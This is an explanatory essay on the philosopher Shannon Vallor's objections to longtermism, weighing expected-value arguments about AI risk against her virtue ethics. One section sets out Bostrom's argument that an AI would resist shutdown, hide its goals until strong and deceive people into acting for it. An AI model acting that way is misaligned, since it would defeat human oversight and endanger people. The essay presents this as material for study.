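# Shannon Vallor's criticism of longtermism and effective altruism

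## What are longtermism and effective altruism, and where does Vallor criticise them?

Shannon Vallor is a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh and a critic of longtermism, the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities of the present. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Vallor objects to the longtermist part of the movement far more than to the rest, mainly in *The AI Mirror* (2024), a book about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people's understanding of themselves.

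### Effective altruism and its longtermists

The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill named effective altruism in 2011, two years after founding Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks its members to pledge part of their income to charity. MacAskill defines effective altruism as both a field of research and a social movement. The researchers use "evidence and careful reasoning" (quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022) to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and the movement acts on what they find.

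Effective altruism's best-known philosophical source is Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Early effective altruists applied this principle to global poverty and farm animals, where they could compare charities numerically. In the standard example, handing out insecticide-treated mosquito nets in malarial regions saves a life for about $4,000 on average. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use this figure, from the charity evaluator GiveWell, as their benchmark for near-term good in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. At that rate, $100 saves 0.025 lives on average, and an effective altruist asks whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

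Some members found the answer in the far future, drawing on ideas older than the movement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. A year later, in "Astronomical Waste", he argued that settling space would be so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top moral priority. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Ord also came to work. His *Superintelligence* (2014) ranked machines whose goals conflict with ours first among existential risks. MacAskill introduced the word "longtermism" in 2017. Ord then defended the view in *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Most of this chronology comes from Crary (2026), *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk by a philosopher hostile to the movement and its ideas, though the dates are easy to check.

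One of the movement's biggest funders was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. MacAskill had met its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2012 and advised him to "earn to give" by taking a lucrative job and donating the proceeds. FTX's charitable Future Fund, with MacAskill among its advisers, committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. Crary (2023) recounts in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* how the public mood turned against the movement after FTX declared bankruptcy in November 2022. According to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*, the Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Vallor's book appeared about seven weeks later.

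Longtermism is usually described as the view of a subset of effective altruists. Johnson (2024), in *AI through the looking glass*, a review of Vallor's book *The AI Mirror*, likewise describes longtermists as growing out of the effective altruism movement. A donor who gives everything to bednets because the evidence for them is good is an effective altruist but need not be a longtermist. The book's reviewer for the magazine *Comment* reverses the relation, calling effective altruism "a type of longtermism".

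Crary disputes even the usual account and says that longtermism came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, started blogs in the 2000s about improving human reasoning, partly so that there would be people able to create and control intelligent machines. He posted there about "effective altruism" in 2007, and Ord was active on one of the blogs by 2009. Gleiberman, a doctoral student at Antwerp, goes further and argues that the movement's main aim in practice is to steer research and policy on emerging technologies, as its founders wanted from the start. The dates support the narrower point that longtermist ideas are older than the name "effective altruism", by eight years if one counts from "Astronomical Waste". They do not show that the people buying bednets had some other aim, or that effective altruism is a kind of longtermism.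 The distinction matters for reading Vallor, because an objection to the weight that longtermists give the far future does not weaken the case for bednets.

### What longtermists claim

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) observes that recent defences of longtermism all appeal in some way to the astronomical scale of the far future. Greaves and MacAskill tabulate the number of future lives in several scenarios. In the smallest, humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives in each century, which makes a hundred trillion lives. In the largest, digital minds fill the Milky Way and the number of lives is a 1 followed by 45 zeros.

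To turn such numbers into advice, longtermists calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They apply this above all to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a one in 100,000 chance that a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If the catastrophe would mean the loss of the hundred trillion lives in the smallest scenario, the spending saves a billion lives in expectation, or one per dollar, although on the same figures it has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of averting nothing. A hundred dollars spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives, while a hundred dollars spent against the catastrophe saves 100 in expectation, four thousand times as many. The larger scenarios widen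 the gap enormously.

A theory about the far future can therefore support work on AI now. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), many longtermists, when pressed, name AI as the leading source of existential risk in this century. The paper adds that doubts about the danger from AI weaken the practical case for longtermism and make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive as causes. Some longtermists have begun to look beyond survival. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that altruists who care equally about all times should also try to influence the values, institutions and distributions of power that might become locked in during the coming century.

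MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that the far future is one key priority, possibly among others. Strong longtermism makes the more demanding claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important decisions today. Greaves and MacAskill split strong longtermism into two theses, which matters a good deal for anyone who, like Vallor, does not begin from consequences.

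The axiological thesis is about which options are best. According to the thesis, in the most important decisions people now face, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. "Far future" means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say a hundred years from now. These decisions are how a society or an individual should spend money that no particular cause has a prior claim on, and which career a person should choose. The thesis is only comparative. Greaves and MacAskill think that something else does many times more good than bednets, not that bednets do little good.

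The deontic thesis is that, in those same decisions, people ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future. This does not follow from the axiological thesis. Someone can agree that an outcome would be best and still deny any duty to bring it about, for instance if doing so would mean breaking a serious promise. Greaves and MacAskill therefore add that one ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. They think that decisions about charity and careers in rich countries meet these conditions. They allow that some acts, perhaps including torture, stay forbidden whatever the stakes. They also concede that their argument as stated would not persuade philosophers who reject the idea of "the good", but reply that even those philosophers must explain why minor constraints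 give way when a huge amount is at stake, and that any such explanation will probably lead to similar conclusions.

### Vallor and the ethics of character

Around 2006, Vallor began to study the ethics of robots that engineers hoped would lift patients and help care for the elderly, along with early social media such as Facebook. In *Shannon Vallor on feminist care ethics, techno virtues and vices*, an interview on The Good Robot podcast, she recalls being interested in how these technologies affected the character traits and moral skills that people bring to their relationships. She published *Technology and the Virtues* in 2016. She then worked at Google as an AI ethicist before moving to Edinburgh, where she holds the Baillie Gifford Chair in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence and directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures.

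Vallor works in virtue ethics, which asks what good character consists in and how people come to have it. Utilitarians instead judge an action by its consequences, and philosophers who believe in moral rules ask what principle lies behind it. Vallor's examples of virtues are courage, honesty, compassion, generosity and wisdom. People aren't born with these but develop them through practice, first by imitating others who already have them and then by refining what they have copied. A soldier in battle needs courage, and so does a medic who has to carry out a painful procedure on a child, but courage looks different in each case. Seeing what a situation calls for takes practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis. Vallor values it especially in new circumstances, where people have to revise the moral scripts they inherited.

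Vallor uses the term "technomoral virtues" for the traits people need to live well with powerful new technologies. In a review with the same title as the book, *The AI Mirror*, Smith and Bakiner (2025) mention honesty, justice, civility, humility, perspective and flexibility. Technology also shapes character, because people form their character through what they do repeatedly, and new tools change what they do every day. One result is what Vallor calls moral deskilling, in which people who leave moral judgment to machines gradually lose the ability to exercise it.

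Someone who thinks about ethics this way will closely examine the comparison between bednets and AI catastrophe before accepting it. Adding up benefits requires a single scale, and Vallor denies that the things that matter in ethics fit on one. She told Nautilus about trying to explain this to the leader of an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. She had said that justice involves conflicting values that are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a single scale, so people have to deliberate and negotiate. He answered that this probably just meant she was "bad at math".

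The longtermist sum also leaves out people's relationships to one another. A nurse has obligations to her patient that she does not have to a stranger, but in the sum every life counts the same, wherever and whenever it occurs. Longtermism also faces a problem of foresight. In *Technology and the Virtues*, Vallor argues that technology now changes so fast that people can hardly foresee what future lives will be like, a condition she calls acute technosocial opacity. Her response is to cultivate people who can cope with surprises, which differs from estimating the value of the next million years.

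These are grounds for distrust, but they fall well short of a refutation. Greaves and MacAskill do not assume that only consequences matter, and they argue that their case holds under several ways of valuing outcomes, including giving priority to the worse off. Vallor's own framework also has trouble finding a common standard. Van Bussel (2025), in *AI as a Mirror*, objects that Confucian, Aristotelian and Ubuntu ethics are radically different conceptions of excellence, so anyone who draws up a global list of technomoral virtues also has to compare things that may share no measure.

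Like longtermists, Vallor cares about the future. Her 2016 book is subtitled *A Philosophical Guide to a Future Worth Wanting*, and she repeatedly returns to climate change.

### Where she writes about longtermism

Vallor has written very little about longtermism under that name. The passage that reviewers quote is on page 80 of *The AI Mirror*, in Chapter 3, "Through the Looking Glass", which deals with imagination and the stories people tell about AGI. Van Bussel reports that the passage describes "strong longtermism". On that view, Vallor writes, even highly speculative threats from the far future "simply dwarf even the most urgent moral claims" of people who are alive now or soon will be. She gives this objection about present obligations a sentence or two, and is equally brief about her doubts about AGI on the next page, where she remarks that AI systems "can't think their way out of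 a paper bag".

The reviewer for Comment quotes the same sentence from page 80 but attributes the view to effective altruists in general. This is too broad because Vallor, according to the same reviewer, grants that many effective altruists invest in good charities and show a commendable concern for others.

Vallor's other relevant remarks are scattered through the book. Her objection about power appears on page 157, in a passage quoted by Hudson (2025) in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, where she complains that the technology industry has rebranded its pursuit of wealth and influence as "altruism". In Chapter 6, "AI and the Bootstrapping Problem", she calls the threat from AGI "negligible" (p. 162), but the chapter is mainly about how humanity can remake itself with the help of practical wisdom, judging by Adewuyi's (2026) summary in *Humans are the Danger, Not AI*. Story (2024), in *Review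 of The AI Mirror*, identifies her targets as Bostrom and Ord for the fear of an AI takeover, and Greaves and MacAskill for longtermism. These citations are Story's, so they don't show that Vallor works through the 2021 paper step by step.

In May 2024, Vallor criticised the habit of calling AI "superhuman" in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, an essay in the magazine Noema that does not mention longtermism or effective altruism. She objects to OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", because it leaves everything that nobody pays for out of the idea of intelligence. She also describes a public exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a prize-winning AI researcher who warns that humans may lose control of such systems. Bengio's warnings, as she reports them, concern the next few years and do not rest on trillions of future lives,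 so her objections to him do not automatically apply to Greaves and MacAskill. She also asks governments to tie economic incentives to "medium- and long-term indicators" of health and sustainability, a proposal few longtermists would oppose.

The interviews add background. In a December 2024 interview with Nautilus, she compared the culture of Silicon Valley to a religion, again without naming longtermism. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The AI Mirror* (2024) is a conversation about the effects of AI on society and the planet, and she held another with the writer Adam Becker in May 2026. None of this is a worked-out case against longtermism, so anyone assessing her criticism has to build a good part of it from one short passage and her wider views on virtue and technology. No longtermist philosopher seems to have answered her by name. Greaves and MacAskill published their paper three years before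 her book *The AI Mirror* came out, and they respond in it to other people's objections.

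## Does longtermism let possible future people outweigh people alive now?

As quoted by Comment's reviewer, Vallor objects that longtermism lets far-future threats ("even highly speculative ones like AGI") "dwarf" the claims of "presently living or soon-to-be-born humans". She credits many effective altruists with supporting good charities, so she is not accusing them of indifference. Her complaint is that in this reasoning a sick child's claim, however urgent, barely affects the answer. Greaves and MacAskill's paper contains the figures needed to check this.

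### One donation, spent two ways

Suppose a donor has $4,000, enough to save about one life with bednets. To value the same gift to AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill start with the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century. They put it at 0.1 per cent or more, which they consider highly conservative because expert judgments tend to fall between 1 and 10 per cent. They then estimate that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes, which lowers the overall risk by one in 100,000. They assume that small gifts have roughly proportionate effects, so $4,000 lowers it by one in 25 billion. With a hundred trillion future lives at stake, the gift saves 4,000 lives in expectation, compared with about one if spent on bednets.

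A billion dollars spent on nets saves 250,000 lives. Spending it on AI safety would do only as much good if it cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 400 million, which is 4,000 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume. If the chance of catastrophe stays at 0.1 per cent, the money would then prevent one catastrophe in 400,000 instead of one in a hundred. They also construct a case in which the chance of catastrophe is 0.001 per cent and a billion dollars removes 0.001 per cent of it, so the nets do 25 times as much good. They call that combination of numbers unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious. They also say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on how cost-effective AI safety work is, so their assumption that a billion dollars would remove 1 per cent of the risk is a judgment.

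The size of the margin explains why Vallor writes "even". Most people would call a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe negligible, her own word for the threat from AGI. But with that chance and the other figures unchanged, AI spending still does four times as much good as the nets.

Other dangers give different results. The table shows the expected number of lives saved by a $4,000 gift, rescaled from Greaves and MacAskill's figures, under their three estimates of the number of future people.

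| Use of $4,000 | 10^14 future lives | 10^18 future lives | 10^24 future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI safety | 4,000 | 40 million | 40 trillion |
| Pandemic preparedness | 0.8 | 8,000 | 8 billion |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.0012 | 12 | 12 million |

On the most cautious estimate (first column), AI is the only one of these dangers where spending does more good than buying bednets. Greaves and MacAskill think the figure in the last column is the lowest reasonable one, but they sympathise with the worry that it comes from tiny probabilities assigned to "highly speculative scenarios" such as settling the galaxy. Vallor therefore has a good reason to single out AGI, because for anyone who distrusts the galactic numbers, the claim that future people vastly outweigh people alive now depends on it.

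### Two ways for people to be speculative

Vallor uses "speculative" to describe the threats, so she is not saying in this sentence that merely possible people should not outweigh real ones. Still, far-future people are speculative too, which can mean either that nobody knows whether they will exist or that their existence depends on what people do now.

The expected-value calculation already accounts for uncertainty about whether future people will exist. This uncertainty also helps the longtermist's case, because allowing for both much smaller and much larger populations raises the expected number of people. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a 50 per cent chance of no future people only halves that number. But a 1 per cent chance of a trillion people per century for a hundred million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million years, multiplies it by a hundred.

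A harder problem is that our choices affect whether future people exist at all. If humanity dies out next year, the people who would have lived in the year 3000 will never exist, and it is unclear whether anyone can be wronged by never being born. Philosophers with "person-affecting" views hold that one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Greaves and MacAskill accept that, on views of this kind, early extinction is in itself at worst neutral, leaving aside the harm to those who die in it.

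In GBH's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now* (2022), MacAskill gives his favourite illustration, broken glass left on a trail, where someone may cut themselves next week or in a thousand years. "Harm is harm," he says. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, states the general premise that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The example makes this premise very plausible, but only because someone eventually walks down the trail. It does not suggest that people who never exist are harmed by not existing, so it does not settle whether possible future people can outweigh people alive now.

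Greaves and MacAskill have a better answer, which is that an AI catastrophe need not mean extinction. A dictator might use advanced AI to entrench a regime for as long as civilisation lasts, or an AI might take over and go on to settle the stars. Either way a large population exists, and work on safety affects how well its members live, which can matter on a person-affecting view. This answer works well for the dictatorship, but less well for the takeover if one also wants to use the cautious figure of a hundred trillion lives. That figure leaves out conscious AI, and an AI that takes over might eliminate human beings and leave a population made up almost entirely of AIs. Someone who holds a person-affecting view and distrusts the larger numbers would therefore have to rest the case mainly on human beings living under a bad regime, and Greaves and MacAskill give no separate probability for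 that.

Vallor's words support the worry about probability, applied to threats. They do not support the view that the unborn have no claims, because she counts "soon-to-be-born" people among those whom longtermists neglect. Those people don't exist yet, and today's choices affect which of them ever will. Her sentence distinguishes the near future from the far future. She also could not deny claims to the unborn and keep her concern about climate change, since Greaves and MacAskill note that almost all the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and that any policy to reduce it will also change who those people are.

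Vallor comes closest to the worry about merely possible people on page 155, in a passage Hudson quotes. She scorns Silicon Valley billionaires who think that multiplying machines with "digital consciousnesses" might be a worthier goal than "sustaining a world for imperfect people". She fears that other minds will replace human ones. Although she is criticizing technology leaders, the passage is also relevant to Greaves and MacAskill, whose largest population figures are for digital minds.

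### Do the longtermists' replies remove the dwarfing?

A longtermist can answer that people alive today keep their full weight, and that the child under the bednet counts for exactly as much as anyone in the year 3000. This is true, but giving everyone equal weight is also why future people together far outweigh present people, since there are vastly more of them.

Giving future people somewhat less weight would not change much. According to a discussion of MacAskill's work in The Philosopher, future claims would easily outweigh present ones in many cases even with steep discounts per person. If each future life counted for one hundredth of a present life, the $4,000 gift to AI safety would still do forty times as much good as the nets. Greaves and MacAskill admit, however, that even a modest discount would defeat their argument if it compounded every year. At 1 per cent a year, a life a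 thousand years away counts for about one 21,000th of a life today. But few moral philosophers accept that the walker who steps on the glass in a thousand years matters so little, and Vallor has never proposed this. Special obligations to one's contemporaries would fit better with her interest in relationships of care. Greaves and MacAskill concede that some plausible theories of partiality give contemporaries extra weight, but they doubt it is enough to change their conclusion.

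Besides arguing from consequences, Greaves and MacAskill make a separate argument about what people ought to do, based on emergencies. In wartime, people may have to give up luxuries, family life and some of their safety because the stakes are high, and few readers agree with Kant that one must not lie even to save a friend. Greaves and MacAskill argue that if high stakes can override ordinary freedoms and minor rules in those cases, the same should hold when the whole future is at stake. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, they and Thornley conclude that people are "morally required" to take up longtermist efforts.

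This argument leaves room for moral limits, but they do not stop longtermists from ceasing to help people alive now. Serious prohibitions protect possible victims of harm. Greaves and MacAskill deny that strong longtermism would have justified the guillotine, even if the French Revolution did good in the long run, partly because a less bloody route to the same good is almost always open. Personal prerogatives let donors keep something back for their own lives and families. If a grant moves from malaria nets to AI safety, neither limit protects the people who would have slept under those nets, because the move breaks no serious prohibition and costs the donor nothing extra.

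A more promising defence of present people comes from philosophers who compare claims one person at a time, rather than adding up tiny benefits to very many people and setting the total against one person's serious claim. The donor's $4,000 improves any one future person's prospects by something like one in 25 billion, while a child in a malarial region gains far more from a net. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same reasoning would rule out duties people may have. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a voter in a general election, also brings each other person only a tiny expected benefit, yet may have a duty to act. In a footnote, however, they allow that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, and that this may make the examples relevantly different from the choice between the near and the far future.

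That footnote is the paper's largest concession to Vallor. Her phrase "most urgent moral claims" fits a theory that compares claims one by one, although she does not develop such a theory in the quoted passage. The difference is clearer for a patient who is already ill than for the standard bednet donation, because nobody knows in advance which child a net will save.

As worded, MacAskill's modest public claim that the far future is one key priority among others avoids the charge. A government that accepts it can pay for both nets and AI safety. But if the population figures persuade someone of that claim, they also support putting future people ahead of people alive now. A donor who accepts the calculation about the $4,000 needs some further reason to spend it on nets.

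Longtermism may not require society as a whole to spend everything on the far future, but it would still favor giving the next donor's $4,000 to that cause over bed nets. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal view that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible. Greaves and MacAskill say that their case depends on how little the world now spends on the far future, and they are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if that spending were already a tenth of world output.

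The philosopher Émile Torres attacked the movement in two essays, including *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) in the magazine Current Affairs. In a reply, Avital Balwit objects that Torres quotes longtermists selectively. Torres cites Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should all be to reduce existential risk, but omits that Bostrom was describing what follows "for standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes Bostrom's remark that a disaster from which humanity recovers would be "a small misstep for mankind", but leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps regard both such a disaster and extinction as unimaginably bad.

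These are good reasons to be careful with Torres's quotations, but they don't help much against Vallor, whose sentence describes strong longtermism without quoting anyone. Greaves and MacAskill's argument is no softer in context, because they begin from utilitarian assumptions, then relax them and keep the conclusion. Balwit defends Bostrom by saying that the smaller catastrophe does not shrink in importance but that the existential one looms even larger. On that reading, the existential catastrophe still dwarfs the smaller one.

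### Tiny probabilities and Thorstad's arithmetic

Other critics object to the calculation without giving present people special weight. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it demands such gambles however small the probability, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

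Fanaticism is hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas, whose argument Greaves and MacAskill report, imagine a long series of gambles that starts with a good outcome for certain. Each later gamble has a very slightly lower chance of winning and a much larger prize. If every gamble is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, even though its chance of winning is tiny. Anyone who rejects that conclusion must hold that, at some point in the series, no prize is large enough to make up for a very slight drop in the chance of winning. Beckstead and Thomas show that this "timidity" has strange results of its own, including extreme aversion to risk.

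Greaves and MacAskill also reply that the odds of making a difference are not that small for society as a whole. People wear helmets and seat belts against risks of one in a million, and a billion dollars spent on AI safety is supposed to cut the risk by one in 100,000. They concede that this reply is less convincing for individuals. A donor who gives $10,000 changes the odds by about one in ten billion, and they know of no everyday decision that people clearly base on odds that small.

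Vallor's complaint differs from the worry about fanaticism, though both concern speculative threats. Tiny probabilities would raise the worry about fanaticism even if everyone at stake were alive today. Ignoring chances below one in a billion would excuse a small donor from the comparison Vallor dislikes, between future people and present ones, but not a government with billions to spend. And if AI catastrophe turned out to be quite likely, the worry about fanaticism would fade, but future people would still far outnumber present ones.

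In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts the longtermists' ethics for the sake of argument. He adds up welfare across all future people, as they do, but argues that they have overestimated the total by many orders of magnitude.

One of Thorstad's complaints concerns recurring risk. If humanity faces a risk r in every century, its chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. When Bostrom calculated the value of cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, he assumed that humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Thorstad answers that even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires the risk to fall below about two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

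Another complaint is that averting one catastrophe does not prevent the others. At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of future lives falls from a hundred trillion to forty billion. On that figure, the $4,000 gift to AI safety saves 1.6 lives in expectation instead of 4,000. At a risk of 1 per cent a century, it saves about 40. Thorstad notes the odd result that the more dangerous one thinks the world is, the less averting any one catastrophe is worth. The longtermist can reply that risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and doubts it.

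Thorstad's last complaint is that longtermists tend to ask how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than how many are likely to be born, as demographers do. In one projection he cites, birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only twenty to thirty billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe.

In comments on an online post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord argues that what Thorstad calls mistakes are different modelling assumptions. He says nobody has to bring the risk down to two in a million by their own efforts, because the calculation only needs some chance that it falls that far. The nautilus and its relatives have survived for 500 million years, and a one-in-400 chance that humanity lasts as long would be enough to give an expected future of more than a million years. The same reasoning supports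 the population figures, since a small chance of a huge future dominates the average. Ord grants that this raises the worry about tiny probabilities, and he suggests that distrust of expected value might be a better criticism than Thorstad's. He also agrees that if the risk stays high, the benefit of reducing it now drops from "overwhelming" to just "large".

The drop matters a great deal for Vallor's objection. Thorstad agrees with longtermists that the option with the larger total is the right choice and disputes only how large the total is, so he would have to give up the nets if better figures favored reducing existential risk. Vallor objects to present claims being outweighed in this way at all, and better figures would not answer her. But Thorstad remarks that moral objections have a difficult task if they first accept that reducing existential risk is orders of magnitude better than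 the alternatives. If obligations to living people count double, for example, they can overcome a margin of 1.6 to one but not a margin of 4,000 to one.

If the future is smaller, the benefit to people alive today also becomes a significant part of the calculation. There are about eight billion of them, so on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures the $4,000 gift to AI safety saves about a third of a present life, if the catastrophe would come while they are still alive, which is less than the nets save. But if the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, the bottom of the experts' range, rather than 0.1 per cent, the gift saves about three present lives. That is more than the nets save, even without counting anyone in the far future.

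## How much of Vallor's objection depends on advanced AI being unlikely?

On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a donor who cares only about people alive today should buy bednets if the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.1 per cent, and fund AI safety if it is 1 per cent. So it matters whether Vallor is right to call the threat from AGI "negligible". Her reasons concern the nature of present systems at least as much as the odds of disaster.

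### The mirror argument

A language model learns statistical patterns from vast amounts of human writing and produces new text that fits them. For Vallor, this text resembles thought as a reflection in a bathroom mirror resembles a face, with no mind behind it. In Story's summary, it follows that unthinking mirrors cannot take us to AGI. Vallor told Nautilus that the models "just recirculate the same patterns and shapes with slight statistical variations". Smith and Bakiner report that she expects the models to do badly at interpreting the past, judging between values that can't be measured on a common scale, and any reasoning that is not straightforwardly deductive, because they lack lived experience.

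Vallor told Nonprofit Quarterly that her mirror metaphor applies to systems trained on human speech, images and decisions. It does not fit AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. She also does not rule out machine minds in principle, but she claims that today's methods do not lead to them. In 2024 she thought many of the feared scenarios were unlikely for "50 or 100 years", if they came at all. She does not seem to have published a new estimate since.

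Whether anyone is near AGI also depends on what the term means. In her Noema essay, Vallor cites IBM's description of a machine with "a self-aware consciousness" as the traditional goal, which OpenAI replaced with its economic definition. She told Nautilus that the target had become "something that your boss can replace you with", and she believes the companies changed it deliberately to hide how far they are from the original one. This is a strong complaint about how the industry talks about human beings, but it gives no reassurance about danger, because a machine without consciousness could meet the new definition and might therefore arrive much sooner than one that met the old definition.

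### What an original proof would show

Mathematics offers a way to test the mirror argument. If a model solves a problem that has been open for decades, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every logical step) accepts the proof, the model cannot have copied the solution from its training data, because nobody had found one. Calling the proof a new arrangement of old mathematical patterns would not set it apart from human work, since Vallor describes human creativity in almost those words. She told Nautilus that people are not locked into the patterns they have absorbed and "can rearrange them in new shapes". She also complained that a model's reasons collapse into nonsense when someone presses it on them, but this is not true of reasons that pass a proof checker.

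Vallor might answer that proofs are deductive, and that she never denied machines could deduce. Checking a proof is deductive, but finding one also requires choosing which ideas to try, and the rules of logic don't determine that choice. Her answer would be stronger if she limited it to ethics, since proving a theorem is no evidence that a model can settle a dispute about justice.

Her remark that AI systems "can't think their way out of a paper bag" ordinarily means that they are incompetent. The sentences that follow, as Comment's reviewer quotes them, are also about competence. They describe systems that are hard to keep working and that suffer "model drift", a rapid loss of performance when real-world data differ from the training data. A proof of that kind would refute the remark as a general claim about ability. But Vallor also holds that thinking is a kind of experience, and that without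 experience it is "like water without the hydrogen". No proof could refute this, because a proof is just as correct if its author feels nothing. She allowed for such cases when she said that language models "do a lot of cognitive labor without thinking". But we can't predict from this view of thinking what machines will fail to do, and calling the threat negligible requires such a prediction.

### Danger without a wish to rule

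Vallor also sees no reason to believe that AGI would want to dominate anyone, and she told Nonprofit Quarterly that today's tools have no desires at all. In Story's summary, she thinks Bostrom's and Ord's fears of an AI takeover come from colonial anxieties about power and domination. Presumably the idea is that people whose societies conquered others expect a stronger intelligence to do the same to them.

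A fear's origin does not show that the fear is mistaken, though it is a reason for doubt if the fear has no other support. Some versions of the fear about AI do rely on an analogy with conquest. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues criticise the assumption that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They point to the Late Devonian, when spreading plants changed the atmosphere and are thought to have helped kill off three quarters of all species, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. The example is awkward for Vallor, however, because the plants would have done this without any desire to dominate.

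Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* doesn't rely on the analogy. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains it by distinguishing final goals, which a system pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are steps towards them. Almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant system might have the goal of making paperclips. Instrumental goals such as acquiring resources and staying switched on help with any final goal. The paperclip system would resist being turned off because it would then make fewer paperclips. It might also hide its goal until it was strong enough to act openly. People would suffer because they were in the way or because, in a slogan quoted in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, they "are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

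The argument for AI risk depends only on how a system behaves, so Vallor could not refute it just by objecting that a machine with no inner life has no goals. A chess program defends its king without wanting to win, and a far more capable system that chose its actions by how well they served a bad target would do the same damage whether or not it felt anything.

Vallor accepts part of this. She told Nonprofit Quarterly that worrying about AGI is not irrational, and that more powerful machines "could still do a lot of damage even if they remain mindless". In the Noema essay she agrees with Bengio that putting powerful, unreliable AI into defence systems and critical infrastructure is dangerous. Those are cases of a tool failing, whereas Bostrom describes a system that succeeds at the wrong thing. Nobody has proved that this will happen, and Häggström concedes that the argument is not a mathematical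 theorem. Richards and colleagues expect a superintelligence to protect the people who supply its power and build its chips, at least until the whole economy runs without them. Häggström thinks an AI without robots could still get people to act for it by deceiving or persuading them. None of these arguments depends on whether machines are conscious.

### The burning roof

Vallor compares governments that prepare for AGI while neglecting today's AI to a householder whose roof is on fire but who won't call the fire brigade until he has a better burglar alarm. The burglar, who "may never arrive", stands for AGI, and the fire stands for harms AI already causes. Her examples of these harms include software that wrongly flagged people for benefit fraud, which caused a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

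She has a related worry about climate change, which she calls an existential risk that is already here and that AI makes worse by consuming electricity and water. She also thinks that talk of superior machines persuades people that humans can't solve their own problems, and she told Nautilus that people won't deal with the climate emergency unless they recover confidence in human judgment. People who hope for advanced AI can put off action as easily as people who fear it. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse on the "tempting plan" of aligning a superintelligence and then relying on it to solve our other problems, which they say makes sense "in many cases". They do not mention the environment, but AlgorithmWatch adds that others expect AI to help deliver fusion power and environmental problems to be resolved as a result.

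Whether fear of AGI draws attention away from present harms is an empirical question, and the little evidence there is goes mildly against Vallor. Häggström describes two studies from 2023. Grunewald found that various measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of the year after two open letters about extreme AI risk that spring, though the letters may not have caused the rise. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first encountered AI safety concerns gave more support to tackling the problems that AI ethicists study. As Häggström reports them, both studies concern AI ethics, so they do not test the charge about climate change. Richards and colleagues say that making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract from climate change, but they infer this from the limits of human attention. They also considered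 AI's own emissions minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole, although they were writing in 2023.

The two causes can also support each other. Häggström reports that many safety researchers now want to slow the development of more capable AI, which would presumably also save electricity.

### If catastrophe could come within years

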